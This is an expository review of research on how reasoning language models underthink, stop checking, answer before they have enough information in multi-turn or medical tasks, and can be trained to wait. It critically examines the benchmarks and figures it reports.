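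On the 2024 AIME problems, QwQ-32B-Preview had an underthinking score of 0.65 and DeepSeek-R1 had a score of 0.37. DeepSeek-R1 had the higher score on the hardest MATH-500 problems and on GPQA Diamond, even though it was more accurate. The score covers only a model's wrong answers, so it compares the two models on different questions, and the stronger model tends to fail on harder ones.

On AIME, these wrong answers used 225% more tokens than the right ones, or more than three times as many. Underthinking here means not pursuing each idea far enough, so a very long trace can consist mostly of shallow work, and someone who counted only the tokens might call it overthinking.

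The claim that models usually had a good idea and dropped it depends heavily on the two judging models. Wang and colleagues report that more than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought. When they tested the judges on 90 thoughts with known outcomes, the judges wrongly approved about 18% of the bad ones. If a trace contained ten bad thoughts and the judges made independent mistakes at this rate, they would approve at least one 87% of the time, even though the model never had a good idea. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and the test used only the final thoughts of traces, so the true rate for abandoned thoughts could be lower. Still, we can't tell from the 70% figure alone how common underthinking is.

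### Making a model stay with an idea

If models fail because they switch to a new line of thought too soon, discouraging the switch should help. Wang and colleagues tested this by lowering the probability of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought. At the strength they chose, a word with a 50% chance of coming next would drop to about 5%. They picked the settings using AIME problems from 2022 and 2023 and ran each test question 32 times.

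| Model and test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Switching words before | Switching words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6 | 59.1 | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH-500 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 | 64.1 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 13.8 | 5.7 |

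Accuracy rose in every row, which suggests that some switches cause errors. But the largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switching words. DeepSeek-R1 gained only 1 point although its switching words fell by more than half, so most of its switches were probably harmless or useful. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%.

Penalizing certain words discourages a model from leaving bad ideas as well as good ones. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a separate model to grade each idea the main model was about to leave. If the grade was above 0.70, the software went back to the point before the switch and inserted a sentence saying the idea looked promising and deserved more work. It did this at most three times per problem.

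In the reported results, the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 40.0%, while the word penalty raised it to 31.3%. On AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 53.3%. Inserting the sentence at every switch, up to the same maximum of three, did not help the smallest model, so the gains seem to depend on choosing the right ideas.

It also depends on the exact threshold, to a degree that is hard to explain. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 in percent.

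| Model | Original | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.69 | Threshold 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 66.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 76.7 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

Moving the threshold by 0.01 should change the decision for only a few ideas, yet it removes nearly all of the gain and leaves three of the five models well below their original accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing the best value is crucial, but it is more likely that the scores are noisy or that the setting was fitted to this test. They say that they averaged 32 answers per question, but every score at these thresholds equals a whole number of problems out of 30, as the score from a single run always does. An average of 32 runs would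 rarely give such a score. Wang and colleagues' smaller gains are better evidence of what a model loses by switching too early.

### Less reasoning on the hardest puzzles

A model may also write less when a problem is too hard. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), using puzzles whose size they could control exactly. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 and eight need 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved checkers and stacks of blocks, and software verified every move in all four.

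The researchers tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On small puzzles, Claude and DeepSeek did about as well or better without a thinking mode. Thinking helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones accuracy fell to nearly zero either way. The reasoning models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, then shorter reasoning close to the size at which they began to fail completely, even though most runs were far below the maximum length. The drop in length was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude.

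Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a basic limit on how reasoning scales with difficulty. They found that reasoning length and accuracy fall at around the same puzzle size, but they did not make a model continue on a puzzle where it had written little. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models failed because they stopped early or would have failed anyway. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to carry it out, did not raise the puzzle size at which they failed, which suggests that they would have failed anyway.

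### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objected that the test design had caused the apparent collapse. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, and a model that recognized this still scored zero.

Lawsen also estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write. At that rate, a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek could use. In one output another user had posted, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to print the 15-disk solution, they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, but there were too few trials for firm conclusions.

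The objection about River Crossing is correct. The one about output length explains less, because most models failed before nine disks, and the full list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped before the limit forced them to. But in an updated version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight disks, the first faulty move typically came around move 40 of 255. If a model were only abbreviating its answer, the moves it wrote should have been correct. The program doesn't settle the question either. Many textbooks contain it, so it shows that the models can reproduce the method, but not that they can follow it for 255 moves.

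Shojaee and colleagues also dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They note that the models mostly failed River Crossing with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, retested both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the problem of output length, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each new request from the position reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. They used only solvable versions of River Crossing, and found that the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. Gemini reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four people, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few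 sequences of moves work.

In the study by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, a fall in total tokens can easily mislead because each run ended at its first mistake. A model that failed on the first request used few tokens in total, however much it reasoned. The researchers therefore looked at tokens per request, which also fell once the puzzles became too hard. But when they had two copies of the model work on the puzzle together, the copies kept writing at length while they failed, often moving the same disks back and forth.

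Newer models do not always write less on puzzles they can't solve. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports results for GPT-5 on 21 kinds of logic puzzle, with five puzzles at each level of difficulty. The table shows the paper's results for five of the 21 kinds.

| Puzzle | Solved, normal | Tokens, normal | Solved, hard | Tokens, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 5 of 5 | 13,840 | 0 of 5 | 40,030 |
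| Light Up | 5 of 5 | 16,346 | 0 of 5 | 29,066 |
| Dominosa | 5 of 5 | 39,934 | 0 of 5 | 21,611 |
| Mosaic | 4 of 5 | 21,926 | 0 of 5 | 8,904 |
| Galaxies | 0 of 5 | 17,833 | 0 of 5 | 5,402 |

GPT-5 failed every hard puzzle in the table, but its reasoning nearly tripled in length on Keen and shrank by more than half on Mosaic. The averages are rough because there are so few puzzles, but they show that models don't always write less when a problem is beyond their ability.

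The difficulty at which models start to fail has also risen. On nine puzzle tasks in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 Pro reliably solved most tasks up to the fifth or sixth level of difficulty, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between the first and third levels on the more demanding tasks. More reasoning can raise this threshold further within the same model. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) varied GPT-5.4's effort setting on logic problems built around "in front of" and "behind". Low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points over no reasoning, and accuracy at medium and high effort stayed close to perfect up to problems of size 1,024. At size 2,048, high effort still gave 94.0% accuracy with the original wording, but only 65.0% on logically equivalent versions of the same problems.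 None of these outputs were cut off, so a limit on output length can't explain the difference.

### Unrelated text that shortens reasoning

In the puzzle experiments, the harder problems also had shorter traces, so it is hard to tell which caused the errors. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) kept the problem the same and changed only the surrounding context. It tested five models on each question alone and in three other settings: after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, after an earlier exchange about a different problem, and together with a second problem to solve in the same reply. Everything needed to answer was in the question itself, unlike in conversations that reveal a task gradually.

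The table shows their results on GPQA Diamond, with accuracy in percent followed by the average number of reasoning tokens. Where one reply answers two problems, the token count is per problem.

| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | After another problem | Two problems at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 (12,364) | 82.1 (6,939) | 83.8 (4,722) | 83.6 (7,279) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 (3,638) | 82.6 (2,047) | 78.5 (1,353) | 79.8 (2,219) |
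| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 (10,762) | 57.6 (3,711) | 72.5 (4,476) | 64.0 (7,466) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 (12,927) | 89.6 (10,922) | 88.7 (3,334) | 89.4 (7,918) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6 (11,121) | 78.0 (7,619) | 73.2 (4,669) | 70.7 (7,635) |

Every model reasoned less in all three settings, but similar reductions had different effects on accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest reduction, using 74% fewer reasoning tokens after another problem. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, so the cut may have removed mostly repetition. After the Shakespeare text, gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning by 66%, and its accuracy fell 20.7 points, from 78.3% to 57.6%.

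That contrast involves two models and two settings, but similar differences appear within a single model. When gpt-oss-120b had two problems to solve, it used more tokens on each than on a problem that followed an earlier one, and its accuracy was 8.5 points lower. Kimi K2 Thinking used almost the same number of tokens on a problem that followed text by Shakespeare as it did when it had two problems, but its accuracy in the two settings differed by 7.3 points. The length of the reasoning can't be the only cause of the errors.

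On 400 mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, adding a second problem had the largest effect on most models, lowering accuracy by about 10 to 20 points. The Shakespeare text lowered it by 2.5 to 9.8 points. An earlier problem usually had a smaller effect, and Kimi's reasoning even became slightly longer. When Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of these problems 50 times each, the Shakespeare text lowered accuracy mainly on the medium and hard problems.

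On the easier MATH-500 problems, even a few hundred unrelated tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer texts cut it in half. On the olympiad problems, replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and their proofs gave nearly the same results. With thinking turned off, the Shakespeare text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's replies by 19%, compared with 53% for its reasoning in thinking mode.

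The models did not seem to confuse the plays with the task. In the traces that Rodionov and colleagues read, Qwen3-32B mentioned them only briefly. In one trace, it wrote that a problem might come from *Coriolanus* but that this didn't matter, then went on with the mathematics.

### Fewer checks after the answer

Most of the shortening came after the model first reached an answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B gave its first candidate answer after an average of 797 tokens with only the problem and 698 with the Shakespeare text added. The reasoning after that answer fell from 2,624 tokens to 1,677. The model stopped reasoning immediately after stating a final answer 68% of the time with the added text and 57% of the time without it.

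The added text could cause this by changing the reasoning itself, for instance by making the model write more confidently and leave less to check. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues took traces that Qwen3-32B had written with added text, removed the last 64 tokens from each, and had the model write 64 new ones. They kept the preceding reasoning the same each time and changed only the text before the problem.

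| Unrelated text before the problem | Traces that ended (%) | New text contained "wait" (%) | New text contained "but" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 11 | 46 |
| 128 tokens | 26 | 10 | 38 |
| 16,000 tokens | 46 | 5 | 20 |

The model was more than twice as likely to stop when its context included 16,000 tokens of unrelated text, even though it was continuing the same reasoning. In one example, it had worked out that 196 has nine divisors. It checked again without the unrelated text, but gave the answer when the text was included. The context alone can therefore make a model stop checking, though the effect varies between models. Gemma 4 31B ended the same traces about equally often with and without the long text, but roughly twice as often after an earlier exchange.

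The added text also raised the confidence that Qwen3-32B reported. Rodionov and colleagues inserted a question about confidence into nearly finished reasoning traces. On traces written without added text, the model chose the highest confidence level 62.0% of the time. When they kept those traces but put 16,000 unrelated tokens before the problem, it did so 90.4% of the time. A rule that ends reasoning once the model states high confidence could therefore end it sooner in a long conversation, even if the reasoning were no better.

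Models that show fewer signs of checking their work aren't always less accurate. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made a 1.5-billion-parameter model much less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "but". The model used about 1,000 fewer tokens per MATH-500 problem, and its accuracy barely changed at any level of difficulty. It may have checked its work in other words, or many of its checks may have been useless. Small models also often reach the token limit when they repeatedly recheck their work, so shorter reasoning probably improved some answers by letting the model finish.

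### Too little reasoning or too much distraction

Unrelated text could cause errors by making a model stop too soon or by making each step of its reasoning less reliable. Rodionov and colleagues tried to separate these two effects on the olympiad problems. They took finished traces that two models had written after the Shakespeare text and added "Wait, let's check everything again." The models then continued with the plays either kept in the prompt or removed. The table shows accuracy in percent, with reasoning tokens in brackets.

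| Setting | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare in the prompt | 67.0 (6,252) | 67.8 (16,415) |
| Extra check, Shakespeare kept | 68.3 (8,058) | 68.5 (18,191) |
| Extra check, Shakespeare removed | 71.8 (10,301) | 69.3 (19,865) |
| Problem alone from the start | 72.7 (9,240) | 74.5 (28,771) |

Another check recovered little of the lost accuracy while the plays were still there. Removing the plays brought Gemma almost back to its normal accuracy, but Qwen remained 5.2 points below its own. The plays seem to have made Gemma's checking less effective as well as less common. But the models also wrote more once the plays were gone, so some of the gain could come from longer reasoning. Qwen never got close to its usual length, and its early mistakes may have been hard to undo. The differences of about 1 point represent only a few problems out of 400 and could be due to chance.

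Asking for more effort in the prompt had mixed results. Rodionov and colleagues told the models to reason as thoroughly as possible and question every assumption. With the Shakespeare text present, gpt-oss-120b wrote 14% more, but its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 61.8%. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 70.5%, though it wrote slightly less.

A training experiment gives the clearest evidence that shorter reasoning only partly explains the drop in accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on examples that mixed in unrelated text and earlier exchanges, so that it would reason at its normal length despite them. On MATH-500 with 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation, its reasoning grew from 1,611 to 2,606 tokens, close to the 2,869 it used on a problem alone. Its accuracy rose only from 89.1% to 89.8%, compared with 96.1% on a problem alone. Training may have taught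 the model to write text that resembles careful checking without actually checking, so the experiment doesn't rule out that real checks would have helped. A user with a long, cluttered conversation would probably do better to move a self-contained problem to a new conversation than to ask the model to think longer.

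## Tests of whether models answer before they have the information

In the Shakespeare experiments, the models always received the complete question, and unrelated text before it shortened their reasoning. Other tests check for premature answering by withholding part of the question. They record when a model answers and what information it had been given by then, instead of counting tokens.

### Questions revealed in pieces

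Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete tasks from existing tests into short messages. In one school mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. The split version starts by asking only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers once it has the rate and the target will probably say 3 hours, and must revise that answer when it gets the message about melting.

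Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or when no pieces were left. This was lenient in that a model could try several times and needed only one correct answer. But nobody told the models that more information would follow.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on 600 tasks of six kinds. On average, models scored 39% lower when a task was split across several messages than when they received the complete version. The rewording needed to split the tasks explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received all the pieces as one list. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of the models.

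| Model | Math, complete | Math, one list | Math, in pieces | Code, complete | Code, one list | Code, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| o3 | 81.6 | 80.0 | 63.1 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 67.3 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 70.9 |

The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others, despite reasoning at length. Their replies were also about a third longer, and Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions about what the user wants. All of these models are at least a year old, and the drop may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

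The models could often solve a split task, but not reliably, and this inconsistency caused most of the loss. Each model attempted each task ten times. Its better runs were only about 16% worse with split tasks, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points.

### Do early answers cause the failures?

Laban and colleagues sorted the conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 40.5, 51.7, 60.4 and 64.4 for the four later fifths. They could do this only for the mathematics and programming tasks, because on the other four kinds of task the models nearly always answered straight away. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.4 when it first answered in the fourth fifth and 50.2 when it first answered in the last.

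This is a correlation, since the models determined when they answered. A model may answer later on the kinds of task it handles well, or answer early on problems it has misinterpreted from the start.

The stopping rule may also have inflated the difference, because a conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly. If the researchers measured timing relative to the number of turns that took place, a correct first attempt always fell in the last turn and counted as late, however soon it came. The early groups would then contain only conversations in which the first attempt was wrong.

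A separate experiment gives better evidence about the cause. After revealing all the pieces of information, the simulated user restated them in one last message, and the model tried again. This raised GPT-4o's average on four kinds of task from 59.1 to 76.6. When GPT-4o received the same list at the start of a fresh conversation, it scored 90.9. Missing information can't explain the remaining 14-point gap, because the last message contained everything the model needed. The earlier conversation still affected the answer, most likely because it included the model's own wrong attempts, although the longer context could also have contributed.

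The length of the programs gives some support to the first explanation. Even correct programs were 27% longer after a split conversation than after a complete request, possibly because code from earlier attempts had stayed in. The results suggest that users should start again with all the requirements in one message rather than keep correcting the model.

### Changing when the question comes

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, controlled when 11 models received information about a case. Their benchmark, MINT, contains 1,035 cases from five existing sets of medical questions. They split each case into pieces, such as the patient's age, symptoms, examination and test results, and presented them over about nine turns on average.

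In one condition, the model saw the diagnostic question and its answer options first, then received the evidence one piece at a time. At each turn it could wait, answer, or change its answer, and its instructions were to wait if it didn't know enough. In the other condition, the same evidence came in the same order, but the question came last. The table shows accuracy in percent on the 600 cases from MedQA, the largest of the five sets.

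| Model | Everything at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: last answer | Question last | Question first: never answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 21.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 0.2 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.3 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 50.3 |
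| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3 | 36.2 | 29.8 | 50.2 | 27.2 |

Every model in the table was less accurate in its first answer than when it had the whole case. Fang and colleagues report that more than 55% of answers came within the first two turns. They state this as a general result, but the accompanying chart covers only GPT-5-mini, on cases split into 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns, so the figure may not apply to all 11 models.

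Some models answered before seeing any evidence. Med42-v2-70B, a model specialized for medicine, answered 99.9% of the time when shown only the question and the options, compared with 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for GPT-5-mini. The largest benefit that Fang and colleagues report from moving the question to the end is 62.6 points, for Med42-v2-70B on a set of skin cases. For that model, the comparison is between guessing without the case and answering with the full case.

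The required format may have led models to answer too early. They had to return only an action, an option and a confidence score, with no explanation, so those without built-in reasoning decided without writing out any reasoning. The same restriction applied when they received all the information at once, so it can't by itself explain the differences between the columns.

### First answers and lasting harm

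A model's first answer can be wrong just because the model hasn't received enough evidence yet. Testing whether answering early does lasting harm requires comparing the model's last answer in the question-first condition with its answer in the question-last condition, because the model has received the same evidence by both points.

Putting the question first made almost no difference to GPT-5-mini's final accuracy (94.8% and 95.0%). Nearly a quarter of its first answers were wrong, but they did no measurable harm as long as it could change them. gpt-oss-20b did slightly better with the question first. Med42-v2-70B scored 10.7 points lower and Qwen2.5-3B 20.4 points lower, so early answers seem to have persisted in these weaker models.

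These results are milder than those from split conversations, where strong models also failed to recover. The tasks may explain the difference. A model in this test can revise a diagnosis just by picking another letter, and the instructions offered that choice at every turn, whereas revising a half-finished program means finding and removing the parts that rest on a wrong assumption.

Fang and colleagues call these revisions self-correction. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in 20.0% of cases and from right to wrong in 1.7%, so it corrected about 85% of its wrong first answers and abandoned about 2% of its right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answers less often, going from wrong to right in 6.2% of cases and from right to wrong in 0.6%. Qwen2.5-3B went from right to wrong more often (16.0%) than from wrong to right (9.6%).

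In the MedQA tests, the model received new evidence between its two answers, so the term "self-correction" overstates what it did. The results show more about how models update on evidence than about how well they catch their own mistakes. When Carlon and colleagues had Qwen3-14B continue from flawed traces without new evidence, it usually stayed wrong, though the tasks and models differ between the two studies.

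Models that waited also left some cases unanswered, which the accuracy figures don't show. When the question came first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never answered 21.7% of the MedQA cases, even after seeing all the evidence. Its 93.2% accuracy must therefore exclude those cases. Counting them as wrong would lower it to about 73%, and MedGemma-27B's accuracy would fall from 76.4% to about 38%. Both models answered nearly every case when the question came last. Ranking models by first-answer accuracy would favor those that most often failed to give a diagnosis.

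Fang and colleagues describe the question-last condition as a tool for analysis, not a way to run a consultation. Patients usually want from the beginning to know what is wrong.

### Laboratory results as a trigger

Some kinds of evidence seem to prompt an answer more than others. Fang and colleagues took MedQA cases with laboratory results and moved those results to the second, fifth or tenth of ten turns. When the results came second, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer right after them in 75.0% of cases, compared with 13.9% when they came fifth and 8.3% when they came tenth. With results in the second turn, the rate was 88.0% for diseases whose diagnosis relies heavily on tests, such as infections and blood disorders, and 45.5% for others, such as skin diseases.

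These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 36, 25 and 11, so the sample was probably small. Some of the decline would occur even if laboratory results were no more likely than other information to prompt an answer, because a model can give its first answer only once, and GPT-5-mini had usually given it well before the tenth turn. A cleaner test would compare how often the model answers at the second turn when that turn contains laboratory results and when it contains something else.

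The position of the laboratory results made little difference to accuracy. Across all 249 MedQA cases with laboratory results, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right 76.8% of the time when the results came early, 77.6% when they came in the middle and 77.1% when they came late. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.5%, 75.6% and 69.1%, respectively.

According to the paper's abstract, holding such evidence back until later prevents a drop of up to 23.3%. But that number matches the gap between Claude's first answer when the question came first (69.1%) and its answer when the question came last (92.4%). The laboratory results were at the end in both cases, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of moving them. There is reasonable evidence that laboratory results can make a model answer earlier, but not that moving them later improves the answer.

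### Counting the missing facts

In both of these tests, the model receives the information whether or not it asks. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MT-InfoSeek, a benchmark of 9,006 tasks in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge in which models have to ask for the information.

They measure how incomplete a problem is by k, the size of the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer whatever those facts turned out to be. Their example is a game of guessing an animal that can swim, with four candidates and three facts to ask about. The table below assumes a shark that lays eggs, though some sharks don't.

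| Animal | Has gills | Lays eggs | Has feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | yes | yes | no |
| Dolphin | no | no | no |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes |
| Turtle | no | yes | no |

No two of these facts are enough to tell all the animals apart. Gills and eggs don't separate the penguin from the turtle, gills and feathers don't separate the dolphin from the turtle, and eggs and feathers don't separate the shark from the turtle. All three facts together separate every pair, so k is 3.

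A player can finish sooner with some animals. Asking about gills identifies the shark in one question. Huang and colleagues say that the penguin takes all three questions, but that seems to be a mistake, since only the penguin has feathers. The turtle needs all three. So k describes the worst case, and a model that stops after one question may have been justified.

In the logic tasks, the models receive a few facts and rules of the form "if Alice is plain and proud, she is smart", and have to decide whether a statement about Alice is true. They can ask about one attribute per turn. Before running these conversations, the researchers asked the models how many facts were missing. The models almost never said that no facts were missing, but when two were, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the right number only modestly improved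 their choice of which facts to ask for.

### Enough information or a lucky guess

A model that answers too early can still be right. On MediQ, an older set of medical cases, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters got 58–69% of multiple-choice questions right from the initial, incomplete description and 86–91% from the full one. A test that scored only the final answer would give the model credit for its correct guesses.

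Huang and colleagues therefore record separately whether the facts a model collected were enough to determine the answer. They also run each problem with each possible answer as the correct one, so that a model gains nothing by always guessing the most likely one. The table shows logic problems with three missing facts. The fourth column, calculated from the second, shows the accuracy expected if a model is always right when it has enough information and guesses true or false at random when it doesn't.

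| Model | Had enough information (%) | Right answers (%) | Expected with coin tosses (%) | Average turns before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 5.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 81.8 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5 | 67.5 | 70.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 3.7 |

The coin-toss estimate is within 3 points of actual accuracy for every model in the table. Qwen3-30B, at 61.8% accuracy, therefore seems to have had enough information to answer about a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. It trailed GPT-5 by 35.5 points in accuracy but by 68 points in information gathered.

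The models that did best asked more questions than they needed to. GPT-5 kept asking after it had enough information in 81.5% of these tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, averaged fewer than three turns on problems with three missing facts. An extra question takes some time, but a model that skips a necessary question has to guess, so tuning a model to ask as little as possible could easily make it less accurate.

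Models that usually gathered enough information in one subject didn't always do so in another. On gene regulation problems with three missing facts, where the model had to work out the final state of one gene, GPT-5 gathered enough information only 60.0% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 95.5% of the time, but only 38.0% of the time on the logic problems. These results don't show that either model generally answers too early or generally waits until it has enough information.

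### What happened when early answers were blocked

Models can fail to gather enough information because they stop too soon or because they ask about the wrong things. To separate these causes, Huang and colleagues required models to ask at least three questions on the logic problems with three missing facts. If a model answered earlier, they rejected the answer and told it to ask again. After three questions, it could stop at any time. The table shows how often the models gathered enough information.

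| Model | Free to answer (%) | Early answers blocked (%) | Turns, free | Turns, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0 | 65.7 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5 | 53.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 81.8 | 82.5 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8 | 88.7 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

Both Qwen models improved clearly. The changes for the other two models were small enough that they could be due to chance, and those models already asked more than three questions on average. So stopping too soon was a large part of the problem for Qwen3-30B. But even with early answers blocked, it lacked enough information in nearly half of the tasks, so it was also asking about the wrong facts.

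The intervention can't be used directly in a product because it requires knowing how many facts are missing. Rejecting an answer also signals to the model that it answered too soon, and the models then asked more questions than the rule required. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to an ability that the models have but don't use unprompted.

A poor first question did little harm by itself. On the logic problems with two or three missing facts, when a model's first question didn't ask for a needed fact but its second did, the model ended up with enough information almost as often as when its first question did. The difference was within 10 percentage points for all 14 models compared.

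### Exploration and unanswerable questions

Games of discovery test something similar, since the player has to keep gathering information with no set question to answer. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) tested models on Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. Most of the models discovered fewer elements than people did, but OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, discovered more.

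Pan and colleagues then looked inside models for two quantities that could guide a choice, namely how uncertain a combination is and how many further discoveries an element might open up. They found uncertainty and the choice itself in earlier layers, but the potential for further discoveries only in later ones. They conclude that the models settle on a choice before that potential can influence it. "Too fast" here refers to layers within a single pass, not to the number of tokens written. The order in which these signals can be detected is only indirect evidence of what caused the choice, though o1's result fits the idea that written reasoning helps.

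More reasoning helped much less when models had no way to find the missing information. In *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), Fan, Li and colleagues removed a necessary condition from questions, as if the apples problem didn't say how many apples the cafeteria bought. The right response is to point out what is missing. Reasoning models wrote far more on these questions than on complete ones, but much of the extra text was repetitive and did not help them reject the question. Models not specially trained to reason gave shorter replies and were better at recognizing that something was missing.

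A shorter trace would not have made the answers to those questions worse. One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer on problems that all have one, so a model gets no reward for declining to answer. However, the comparison is between different models, so it doesn't prove that the reasoning itself made them worse at noticing missing information.

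### Teaching models to wait

The simplest remedy is to warn the model in the prompt. Huang and colleagues normally reminded models that the information might be incomplete. When they removed this reminder from the logic problems, Qwen3-4B had enough information 14.1 points less often, while GPT-5-mini's result barely changed. Such a reminder therefore helps some weaker models, but models in the medical tests answered early even when told to wait.

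*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trains the behavior instead. It starts from the fact that the same model solves a task when given all the information at once but fails when given it in pieces. The model already has the ability, so it can serve as its own teacher.

In the first stage, the model learns from example conversations. While information is missing, the assistant in these examples waits to answer or, later in the conversation, asks for a specific missing detail. Its final reply is a correct answer that the model itself wrote when given the whole problem as a list. This stage alone made models too reluctant to answer.

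The second stage corrects that. The model works through a split conversation and writes its own intermediate replies. A frozen copy of the original model receives the same information as a single list and writes an answer. Training then compares the two models' probabilities for each token of that answer and adjusts the first model to match the copy. Since both models have the same information by then, any difference in their probabilities comes from how they received it.

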